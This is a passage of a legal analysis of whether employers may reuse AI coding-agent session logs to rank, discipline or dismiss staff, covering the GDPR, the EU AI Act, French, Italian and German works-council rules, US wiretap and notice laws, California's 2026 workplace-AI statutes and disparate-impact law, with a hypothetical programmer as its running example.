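The ranking needs a legal basis. The GDPR offers six, listed in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *MK v K GmbH* (2024). Two of them, protecting someone's life and carrying out a public task, are irrelevant here. No law requires a company to rank its programmers, and it can perform Dana's employment contract without doing so. That leaves consent and the employer's "legitimate interests".

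Consent is a weak legal basis for processing employees' data because it must be freely given, and an employee may reasonably fear the consequences of refusing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said in 2020 guidelines that employees' consent is unlikely to be free for most data processing at work. It made an exception for cases where refusing has no bad consequences, such as declining to appear in the background when a film crew visits the office. Employees can also withdraw consent at any time, so a ranking of staff that relies on it could suddenly lose many of the people in it.

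Legitimate interests are a more promising legal basis for the employer. Wanting a productive team is legitimate, but the ranking must also be necessary for that goal, and the employees' interests must not outweigh the employer's. Dana's manager could review her finished work instead, which would reveal more about its quality and less about how she spent the morning. Dana could also object, and the company would then need compelling reasons to continue. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks.

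Even with a legal basis, the company may use only the data it needs. To rank employees by accepted code, it doesn't need prompts or file names. The company must also delete data when it no longer needs it. If 90 days are enough for security, it can't keep full traces for a year just to have them for an annual review. It could calculate monthly totals and delete the traces, but the totals would still be personal data and would need their own justification.

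Before reusing the data, the employer has to tell staff about the new purpose. Systematic monitoring of employees often also requires a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks and how to reduce them.

Dana can ask for a copy of her data, but she might not learn who has read it. In 2023, the Court of Justice decided a case brought by a man who was both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank, Pankki S. He wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer records. The court held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but not normally their names. An employer that tells Dana who opened her sessions therefore does more than the GDPR usually requires.

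### Fines for monitoring staff

The French regulator CNIL's fine against Amazon's warehouse company over its handheld scanners is probably the closest precedent for a reused agent log. CNIL objected to three measures. The first flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, the second recorded when a scanner had been idle for more than ten minutes, and the third recorded idle periods of between one and ten minutes.

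CNIL accepted that Amazon's supervisors could use productivity data as it arrived, for example to help a worker in difficulty. But Amazon kept detailed figures on every worker for 31 days, and CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough for planning and appraisals. Under this reasoning, an employer could perhaps give Dana's manager her weekly totals, provided it had announced that purpose, but not the time she spent on each approval.

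The decision also poses a problem for safety teams. Amazon defended the 1.25-second measure as a way to find people who scanned too quickly and made mistakes, and a safety team would look at Dana's three-second approval for much the same reason. A company could argue that deleting invoices does more harm than misplacing a parcel, and that it times only risky commands. That argument would be weaker if the company timed everything Dana did. Amazon could appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so neither the €32 million fine nor CNIL's reasoning is necessarily final.

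The fashion chain H&M received a larger fine, €35.3 million, in 2020. According to Gelman and colleagues, managers in Nuremberg kept details of employees' health, time off and family problems on a network drive, and this came to light when the drive was accidentally exposed. The case is a less useful precedent because the managers gathered the information themselves, partly from private conversations. But a log of prompts could contain similar details if employees ask an agent to help them write to HR about an illness.

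Both fines are far below the GDPR maximum for large companies, which is 4% of worldwide annual turnover. Gelman and colleagues put the potential fine for Barclays over its monitoring software at up to $1.2 billion.

### What the AI Act requires employers to log

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in employment, education and policing. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working.

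Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the matching duty in Article 16. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation using the system. Each must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Data protection law can therefore require earlier deletion.

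Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, and must tell affected workers and their representatives before using it at work. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the employer must tell those people that it does.

None of these three articles lists what an employer may do with the logs, but data protection law still restricts their use. Article 2(7), printed in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps that law in force for personal data processed under the Act. The six-month rule requires a company to store a log, which gives it a legal basis for storing the log but not for ranking staff with it.

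The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how the police handle personal data, sets a stricter rule. It requires logs of who consulted or disclosed a record and why, and Article 25 allows these logs to be used only for checking that the processing was lawful, self-monitoring, keeping the data intact and secure, and criminal proceedings.

This is close to the ban on secondary use that some people want for agent logs, but it doesn't shield police staff from discipline. Under the directive's introductory text, self-monitoring includes internal disciplinary proceedings, so a force can use the log to discipline an officer who looks up a former partner. It probably could not use the log to rank officers by number of searches, unless a court read "self-monitoring" very broadly.

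A similar list in the AI Act would have spared employers and staff much of the argument over compatibility. Without one, each company has to apply the GDPR's five compatibility factors itself and may reach the answer it wants.

### Which agents count as high-risk

Dana's coding agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act looks at the purpose the provider intended, which here is writing software. The Act would therefore not require her employer to log it. Many oversight logs of office agents will be voluntary for the same reason, though a company could still need one to meet its security duties under the GDPR or another law.

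An AI system for judging Dana would be different, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended for decisions on promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating workers. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system falls into this last group if it is meant either to monitor or to evaluate workers, even if nobody's pay depends on the result. Counting completed tasks qualifies as measuring performance.

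The table applies the draft guidelines to tools that Dana's employer might use. The Commission did not discuss these exact cases.

| AI system | Probably high-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | No | Its purpose is to write software |
| Tool that searches agent logs for attacks | No, while the company uses it for nothing else | It only protects company assets |
| Tool that scores programmers from the same logs | Yes | It evaluates performance |
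| Agent that gives the best faults to the fastest programmers | Yes | It allocates work by behaviour |
| Agent that gives faults to whoever is free | No | Availability is an objective criterion |
| Tool that warns only Dana that she is approving too quickly | No, if it isn't designed to make her produce more | It supports her and reports to nobody else |

The second and third rows could describe the same software. The Commission's exemption for security tools applies only while the employer doesn't also use them to assess staff. An employer that starts doing so can therefore change a tool's legal category without changing its code.

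Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes over the legal duties of its provider. The original provider must normally supply documentation and technical access. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still exempts a provider that clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Dana's employer might then have to prove, without help from the company that built it, that a security tool is accurate and fair enough to judge programmers.

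Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a high-risk system that ranks workers remains high-risk even if a person approves the ranking, because human oversight is a duty that comes with such systems. A company in Meta's position could not rely only on saying that people made its decisions. Splitting the work among agents doesn't change the classification either. If one agent collects approval times, another summarises them and a third ranks the programmers, the Commission would assess all three as a single system.

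An exemption covers narrow or preparatory tasks. The Commission's example is a tool that collects attendance records employees have entered themselves and sends them to managers without scores or recommendations. A plain monthly table of token totals might qualify by analogy, although the totals are recorded by software, not entered by employees. A ranking almost certainly wouldn't, because the exemption excludes profiling, which under the GDPR includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. Freshfields notes that a provider relying on the exemption must still register its system in an EU database.

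A manager who sorts an ordinary spreadsheet by token count is probably not using an AI system, even if the result is the same as the scoring tool's. The sorting would then fall outside the AI Act, though the GDPR would still apply.

The Commission's interpretation may also change. EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reported that the draft is not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Courts can disagree with the final version too.

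### When the rules start

The duties for high-risk employment systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them by 16 months through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July.

For employment systems, the logging duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 and the duty to inform workers will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The omnibus did not change the content of the three logging articles.

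Systems already in use before the new date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. An employer that installs a staff-scoring tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these duties, while one that installs the same tool a month later would have to comply at once. This gives employers a reason to install such tools before the date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

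The delay doesn't affect the GDPR, which already applies to every log that identifies an employee. A separate package on data and cybersecurity would amend the GDPR, but it was still under negotiation in July. Freshfields expected an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### Notice in France, agreement in Italy

Article 88 of the GDPR lets member states add more specific rules for employment, by law or through collective agreements. Those rules must protect employees' dignity and rights, particularly with regard to monitoring at work. The GDPR's general principles still apply, so Gelman and colleagues go too far when they write that it leaves workplace privacy to the member states.

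French law focuses on advance notice. An employer can't collect information about employees with a device it hasn't told them about. An employer with at least 50 employees must also consult the works council before introducing a means of monitoring them. The council gives an opinion and can't veto the plan, but courts enforce the duty to consult it. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre made a company suspend new AI tools because it had started piloting them before the council gave its opinion.

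Courts can sometimes admit a log as evidence even when the employer used it unlawfully. In 2020, France's Court of Cassation heard the case of a journalist dismissed by the news agency AFP, which had identified him from log files and an IP address. The court treated these as personal data that AFP should have declared to CNIL under the law at the time. But it held that judges could still admit unlawful evidence if the employer couldn't prove its case without it and the intrusion was proportionate. CNIL might therefore fine a French employer for misusing an AI agent's log, and the employer might still win the dismissal case.

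Article 4 of Italy's 1970 Workers' Statute restricts equipment that makes it possible to monitor workers remotely. An employer may install such equipment only for organisational needs, safety at work or the protection of company property, and must first reach an agreement with union representatives or obtain permission from the labour inspectorate. Tools that employees use to do their work are exempt.

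A coding agent is such a tool, but a recorder that the company adds to it may not be. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made a similar distinction for email. In guidance from June 2024, it accepted that an employer may keep email metadata, such as senders, recipients and times, for a short period to run the service, and suggested a limit of 21 days. Keeping the metadata longer would normally require the union agreement or official permission. By analogy, an Italian employer that stored agent logs for six months would probably need one of these, even if it only wanted to catch intruders.

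The Garante has also fined employers over such records. In 2022, it fined the Lazio region €100,000. The region had kept staff email metadata for 180 days for general security, then used it to investigate a suspected leak from its legal office. This is closer to secondary use of an oversight log than the Amazon case is, although the region reused the data for an investigation rather than a ranking. In 2025, the Garante fined Lombardy €50,000 in a case involving email metadata and 12 months of web-browsing logs.

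Despite these fines, Italian law lets employers reuse information collected lawfully under Article 4 for any purpose connected with the employment, including discipline. The employer must have told staff how the tools work and how it carries out checks, and it must comply with data protection law. The unions' main chance to prevent a ranking is therefore when they negotiate the agreement to install the recorder.

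### Consent in Germany

German works councils have more power, because section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long applied this to any equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides.

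A company agent that logs Dana's sessions under her name would almost certainly qualify, even if the employer wanted the log only for security. The council could then insist on limits before the first session. But it can't use this right to enforce every privacy rule. CMS's *EuGH* cites a 2024 decision by the labour court of appeal in Hesse that the right doesn't cover data protection as such.

The Hamburg Labour Court reached a different result for ChatGPT on 16 January 2024. The employer, a medical technology manufacturer, let staff use AI tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense (Fingerle and Schubert, 2024). It published guidelines on its intranet, and the works council sought a temporary injunction against the guidelines and the use of the tools.

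The court refused. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, the tools were not installed on the company's systems, and any record of their use came from the web browser's normal operation. OpenAI might store what an employee typed, but the employer couldn't see it, so the court found that surveillance put no pressure on employees. Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the decision to employers that don't provide their own AI infrastructure. Dana's employer provides the agent and can read the log, so the same reasoning would probably give her works council a say.

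The distinction lets an employer avoid negotiating with the works council by leaving staff to use private accounts. This protects staff from monitoring by their managers, but it leaves no oversight log if an agent deletes something. A works council that cares about safety as well as privacy might do better to accept a company log with strict limits on its use.

### What a works agreement can and cannot permit

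A German company signed an agreement with limits of this kind in 2017, when it was testing the personnel software Workday. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the agreement barred the company from using Workday for human resources management, such as appraising staff, during the test. It also allowed the company to transfer only the data it listed, mainly names, work contact details, workplaces and starting dates.

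But the company sent more to its parent company's server in the United States, including employees' pay, tax numbers, private contact details and marital status. The chairman of the works council sued, arguing that the company could have tested the software with invented data and that the transfer had gone beyond the agreement.

The Court of Justice ruled in case C-65/23, referred by the German courts, that a works agreement cannot authorise data processing that would otherwise breach the GDPR. According to the Hans Böckler Foundation's summary (2024), an agreement must comply with the GDPR's principles and its rules on legal bases and sensitive data. Courts must also review fully whether the processing is necessary, and cannot simply trust that the employer and the works council struck a sensible balance.

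The ruling protects employees from a weak or badly advised council. Dana could still challenge the ranking as unnecessary even if her council had accepted it in exchange for a pay rise. An employer therefore can't treat the council's signature as final.

In May 2025, the Federal Labour Court awarded the chairman €200 of the €3,000 he had asked for after losing control of his data, heise online's *Too much data in the cloud* reports. He won a fifteenth of his claim, and the court's record, *8 AZR 209/21*, shows that he had to bear fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of two appeals. Few employees would go to court on those terms. An employer would have more to fear from a regulator, or from thousands of employees claiming €200 each.

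## What United States law allows

If Dana Ortiz worked in Texas, her employer could probably use a security log to rank her without breaking any privacy law. The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so no federal rule requires a new use of her data to be compatible with the original one. Gelman and colleagues quote a description of American workplace privacy law as a patchwork that "leaves huge gaps in protection". Federal law limits how employers capture communications and forbids a few uses of what they learn. Some states require notice of monitoring, and California has gone further.

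### Capturing prompts and reading them later

The federal Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept an electronic communication. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and contents include anything about its substance or meaning. Dana's prompts have contents but her token count almost certainly doesn't, so an employer that ranks staff only by counts is unlikely to violate the Act. Courts have generally held that interception must happen while the message is travelling. A gateway that copies prompts on their way to the model meets this requirement, but a program that collects prompts already saved on Dana's laptop probably doesn't.

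The U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023) contains two exceptions that employers can use. The first allows interception if one party consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or civil wrong, so most companies have staff accept a monitoring policy. The second allows the provider of a communication service, which may include an employer running its own network, to intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect the provider's rights or property. This second exception covers looking for a malicious agent but not ranking programmers.

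Consent to monitoring can have limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a saleswoman who agreed to monitoring of her sales calls had not agreed to monitoring of her personal calls. Her employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to learn that it was personal. By analogy, if Dana agrees to have her work sessions logged, her consent might not cover a letter to her doctor that she asks the agent to draft.

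These limits apply to capturing a message. The Act forbids using its contents only if the person using them knows, or has reason to know, that the interception was illegal. If the company captured Dana's prompts lawfully for security, the Act probably doesn't stop human resources from reading them a year later. If the capture was illegal, using the prompts to rank her would be a further offence. The maximum prison sentence is five years, and the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* puts the maximum fine for an organisation at $500,000.

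A companion law, the Stored Communications Act, forbids unauthorised access to stored messages. Whoever provides the service can authorise access, so a company can generally read the logs on its own servers, but it can't log in to Dana's personal AI account. Gelman and colleagues cite *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp*, in which a New York federal court found that an employer had violated the Act by opening an employee's personal email accounts, and barred it from using the emails in the case.

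### Where notice is enough

New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing if they monitor email, phone calls or internet use. *Employers engaged in electronic monitoring; prior notice required* (New York State Senate, 2022) also requires employees to acknowledge the notice and employers to post it where employees can see it. An agent that sends prompts to a remote model uses the internet, so logging it probably counts as monitoring internet use.

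The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of email, voicemail or internet use, don't target a particular person, and exist solely to maintain or protect computer systems. An employer might claim this exemption for a security log, although the exemption is a poor fit for a log that attributes every command to Dana. Once the company uses the log to rank staff, protecting systems is no longer the log's sole purpose, and the claim fails. Reusing the log can therefore create a duty to give notice that arguably didn't exist before.

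The duty is easy to meet because the statute requires only a general warning that any electronic communication may be monitored at any time. An employer can give that warning without mentioning rankings. Gelman and colleagues describe the notice more broadly, as covering the nature, extent and purpose of monitoring. Fines start at $500 and reach $3,000 for a third offence, and, according to Workplace Privacy Report, only the attorney general can enforce the law. Connecticut and Delaware also require notice.

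Maine's law on employer surveillance took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Bernstein Shur's *Maine Enacts Law to Protect Workers from Employer Surveillance*. The Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) says that employers must inform employees before surveillance begins, repeat the notice in writing every year, and tell job applicants during interviews. Employees can also refuse to install monitoring apps on their own devices. In Maine, Dana could therefore refuse a recorder on her own phone but not on the company's laptop. Fisher Phillips' *Maine Sets New Restrictions on Workplace Monitoring and Surveillance* says that the penalty is $100 to $500 per violation and that employees have no right to sue.

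### Where notice is not enough

An employer can't use a monitoring notice to justify punishing people who organise. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees, with or without a union, when they act together over pay or working conditions. It doesn't cover supervisors or managers.

Suppose Dana asks the agent to draft a message inviting colleagues to complain about the ranking. Dismissing her for this would very likely be illegal. Searching everyone's prompts for the word "union" would probably be illegal too, because the Act bars employers from spying on protected activity. A security log that happens to capture Dana's message is harder to challenge, because nobody set it up to find such messages.

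In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, proposed a tougher approach. Monitoring would be presumptively illegal if, taken as a whole, it tended to deter a reasonable employee from organising. The acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. Where staff have a union, the employer must usually bargain before it introduces new monitoring. The board can order an employer to reinstate a worker with back pay, but it can't fine the employer.

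### Four California laws

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), which sponsored or co-sponsored all four, notes that Newsom vetoed an earlier version of SB 947 in 2025.

| Law | Main rule | Starts | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | A person must corroborate discipline or dismissal that relies mainly on an automated system | 1 July 2027 | $500 per violation |
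| AB 1883 | Employers may not use AI surveillance tools to infer emotions or collect neural data | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| AB 1331 | Employers may not monitor staff in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 per violation |
| SB 951 | A mass-layoff notice must give details of any jobs that AI replaces | 1 January 2027 | Up to $500 a day for failing to give the required notice |

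The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps collect, employees' data, activities or communications by means other than direct observation by a person. A tool that records agent sessions easily meets this definition. AB 1331 uses nearly the same definition, but neither law restricts surveillance tools in general, so meeting the definition has little legal effect by itself.

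SB 947 has a narrower scope. According to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), it defines an automated decision system as a computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and issues a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. The system must also assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. The law excludes databases, datasets and other compilations of data.

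| What Dana's employer uses | Workplace surveillance tool? | Automated decision system? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder that logs her sessions | Yes | No, because it doesn't score or recommend anything |
| The stored log | Probably, as part of the recorder | No, because it is a dataset |
| Dashboard of token totals | Probably | Probably not, because it only compiles data |
| Dashboard that labels staff "AI Native" or "AI Enabled" | Probably | Probably, if managers use the labels in decisions about people |
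| Spreadsheet that a manager sorts by token count | Doubtful | Unclear |
| AI that scores staff from their logs | Yes | Yes, if the scores affect people's jobs |

The spreadsheet is hard to classify because a sorted list works much like a score, but the manager has only rearranged a dataset. An employer that wants to avoid SB 947 has a reason to prefer the spreadsheet, even if the same people lose their jobs either way.

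### What the human reviewer has to do

Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output.

Suppose a system scores Dana at 31 out of 100, largely because the log contains 95 lines of accepted code for her on a day when a colleague had 400. A reviewer could read her finished work and talk to her manager, but the law also allows the reviewer to corroborate the decision with the data behind the score. An earlier version of the law, given in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have required an independent investigation. Checking that the log contains 95 lines would confirm the count but not that Dana is bad at her job, though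 an employer might argue that this check is enough. A good reviewer could still reject the score as misleading because Dana was working on an unfamiliar module.

The employer must give an employee who loses their job this way a written notice that says it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the system's output, and whom to contact. On request, the employer must also give the employee a "meaningful, objective description" of their data that the system used. Lawmakers had earlier proposed requiring a copy of the most recent 12 months of that data.

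These rights depend on the word "primarily", which the law doesn't define. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* criticized the vetoed 2025 bill for not clearly explaining the difference between relying solely and relying primarily on a system. The difference between "primarily" and "partly" matters even more to Dana, because if her employer treats the score as one factor among several, it owes her no notice, and she may never learn that she had a score. But if the state brings a case and shows that the employer used such a system to discipline her, the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

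The review requirement doesn't cover pay or promotion, so Dana could lose her bonus over a low score without anyone having to corroborate it. Whether it covers layoffs is less clear. SB 947 refers to a "termination decision" without defining it, and in ordinary English a layoff terminates someone's employment. But California's layoff-notice law uses "termination" for closing a site and treats layoffs separately, so employers could argue that layoffs aren't covered. The ordinary meaning seems more likely to prevail because SB 947 is about decisions on individual employees.

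Some uses are illegal even with a human reviewer. An employer may not use an automated system to break labour or civil rights law, infer an employee's protected status, or predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers. A program that searched Dana's prompts for signs that she was about to take medical leave, so that her manager could dismiss her first, would fall under this ban.

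### Emotions, bathrooms and mass layoffs

ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes AB 1883 as a ban on using biometric data to predict workers' emotional states, but the final text doesn't limit the ban to biometric data. If a company uses an AI model to identify frustration in Dana's prompts, the model is inferring her emotional state, even if the company only wants to improve the agent. A report that she approves commands too quickly doesn't infer an emotional state, because it describes what she did.

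AB 1883 also states that it doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer might read this as permission to look for stressed employees before they approve something dangerous. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026) reads it more narrowly, as allowing safety tools that don't infer emotions or collect neural data. The wording supports either reading. Neural data means measurements of the nervous system, such as a headset's recordings of brain activity, so an ordinary agent log contains none.

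AB 1331 barely affects agent logs. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026), it gives employees the right to leave surveillance tools behind when they enter a bathroom, with exceptions for staff who must stay available and for some badges and alarms. Employers may still check when someone enters and leaves. If an employee leaves her laptop at her desk to use the bathroom, the log will show only a gap.

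California's SB 951 applies when an employer uses what it has learned from agents to replace people. The state already requires 60 days' notice when a site that has employed at least 75 people lays off 50 or more within 30 days. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), if replacing jobs with AI or other automation is a substantial cause of the layoffs, the notice must also state how many jobs are being replaced, which tasks will be automated and what type of system will be used. The state will publish summaries, and a report to lawmakers on AI and hiring is due by 1 January 2028.

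If Dana's employer studied its logs, found that agents could fix most billing faults and laid off 60 programmers, it would have to list fault-fixing as an automated task. It wouldn't have to mention the logs or explain why it chose those 60 people. If it made the cuts to save money and used AI only to choose whom to dismiss, it wouldn't have to give the extra details.

### Arguments for and against the California laws

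The Federation of Labor Unions argues that the laws keep people in control of AI, limit surveillance and put workers first, and that polls show support across the political spectrum. Sen. McNerney's office, which promoted SB 947, said that employers were using AI to boost productivity with "no safeguards in place to prevent harm to workers". The Assembly's privacy committee argued more broadly in its analysis of *AB 1883* (2026) that people shouldn't have to give up their privacy for a job.

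Business groups objected to the cost and breadth of the rules. The California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the vetoed 2025 bill for the same reasons. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) objected that SB 947 regulates "low-risk applications" and imposes compliance burdens and legal risk. The complaint is fair for scoring tools that have little influence on decisions, because employers will have to document how much they relied on them.

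The final version of AB 1883 restrains productivity monitoring only if the tool infers emotions or collects neural data, although the Farm Bureau also wrote that the bill severely restrains such monitoring and lets employees sue. Lawmakers deleted the provision authorising employees to sue, as CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows, but a leftover clause still refers to employees recovering penalties. An earlier round of amendments had removed bans on inferring religion, disability or protected activity, so unions got much less than they first asked for.

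The financial risk depends on how courts count violations. If an employer illegally used an emotion-reading tool on 500 employees for 20 working days, the penalties could total up to $250,000 if courts counted one violation per person, or up to $5 million if they counted one per person per day. Under SB 947, an employer that wrongly dismissed one person might pay a penalty of only $500, but a court could also award punitive damages and legal fees.

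### California's privacy rules

The California Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees since 1 January 2023, when an exemption expired. Gelman and colleagues' statement that it doesn't require employers to notify employees is out of date. The Act applies to companies with annual revenue above roughly $27 million and to some smaller ones that handle a lot of personal data, but not to government bodies or most non-profits.

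When a company collects personal data, it must state what it will use the data for. It needs an employee's consent for a new use unless the employee would reasonably expect that use, given their relationship with the company and what it told them. This rule is the closest American equivalent of the GDPR's compatibility test, and using a log described as a security measure to rank staff would probably fail it. Here too, a company can avoid much of the problem by announcing both purposes at the start.

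Dana can also ask her employer for the specific data it holds about her, and the employer normally has 45 days to respond. At companies the Act covers, this right gives workers much of the access that lawmakers cut from SB 947.

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, but companies already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover decisions about pay, promotion, the allocation of work and dismissal. Companies must give workers notice beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology, and in some cases let workers opt out. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making, so they don't apply if a manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to reject the score.

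A ranking can therefore fall outside both sets of rules. If Dana's manager bases her bonus mainly on her score but also reviews her work properly, SB 947's review requirement doesn't apply because a bonus isn't discipline, and the privacy regulations don't apply because a person made the decision.

The company may still need to write a risk assessment, because the regulations require one for automated processing that infers employees' performance from systematic observation. Companies that started such processing before 2026 have until 31 December 2027 to complete the assessment, while those that start later must complete it before they begin.

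### When a neutral count discriminates

A token count can disadvantage people because of their sex or health even if it contains no information about either. Holland & Hart's *When 'Neutral' AI Metrics Aren't* (2026) draws this lesson from the Meta lawsuit, whose plaintiffs say that the use of activity totals penalized them for taking protected leave.

The federal Family and Medical Leave Act forbids employers from treating protected leave as a negative factor in employment decisions. Selecting people for layoff by annual token totals, without adjusting for leave, would probably break this rule. But if a bonus depends on reaching a set target, federal regulations let an employer withhold it from someone who missed the target because of leave, as long as the employer treats comparable kinds of leave the same way.

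Civil rights law also prohibits some neutral practices that have a disparate impact, meaning they harm one protected group much more than another without adequate justification. Suppose a company's engineering department has 100 women and 300 men, and the company lays off the 40 people in it with the lowest token totals, 20 women and 20 men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 300 |
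| Laid off | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) |
| Kept | 80 (80%) | 280 (93.3%) |

In the company's layoff, women lose their jobs at three times the rate of men, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in a thousand such layoffs. Federal agencies use a rule of thumb that a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of another's suggests a problem. But the company passes this test, because women's chance of keeping their jobs is 86% of men's. Courts can also consider how unlikely the gap is to arise by chance, which is much more informative here.

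The company could defend the token count by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. This would be hard, since the JetBrains study found that tokens are a poor measure of what engineers produce. Even if the company succeeded, the women could still win if it refused a fairer method that served its needs equally well, such as counting only the months each person worked. The company may also have to adjust the target for an employee whose disability slows their typing.

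An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but employees can still bring them. California's regulations on automated decisions and discrimination have applied since 1 October 2025, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026). A manager's approval doesn't make a discriminatory ranking lawful. Holland & Hart advises that the reviewer should know how the system produced the ranking, whether it accounted for protected absences, and how to override it.

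### Who can get the evidence

Dana can use her privacy rights to obtain her own token count, but she would need everyone's counts for a disparate-impact claim. She would normally get them through discovery in a lawsuit. If she signed an arbitration agreement, the arbitrator may allow less discovery, and the Supreme Court held in *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018) that employers can enforce agreements requiring employees to arbitrate individually. Like the Meta plaintiffs, each of the 20 women in the example might then have to seek the same records alone.

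An employee's arbitration agreement doesn't bind public agencies, so California's Labor Commissioner can investigate a violation of SB 947 and take the employer to court even if every employee has agreed to arbitrate. Employees may also be able to sue, because California's Private Attorneys General Act lets them seek many civil penalties on the state's behalf. In 2023, the California Supreme Court held that an employee sent to arbitration over their own claim can still go to court to seek penalties for violations against colleagues. SB 947's final text doesn't exclude such suits, but no court has yet decided whether employees can bring them.

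Each of these routes works only if the records still exist. California's discrimination regulations require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. A company that deletes agent logs after 30 days may therefore have to keep some of the data much longer once it uses the logs to score staff. Keeping the data would help Dana prove discrimination, but it would also let her employer search four years of records about her working habits.
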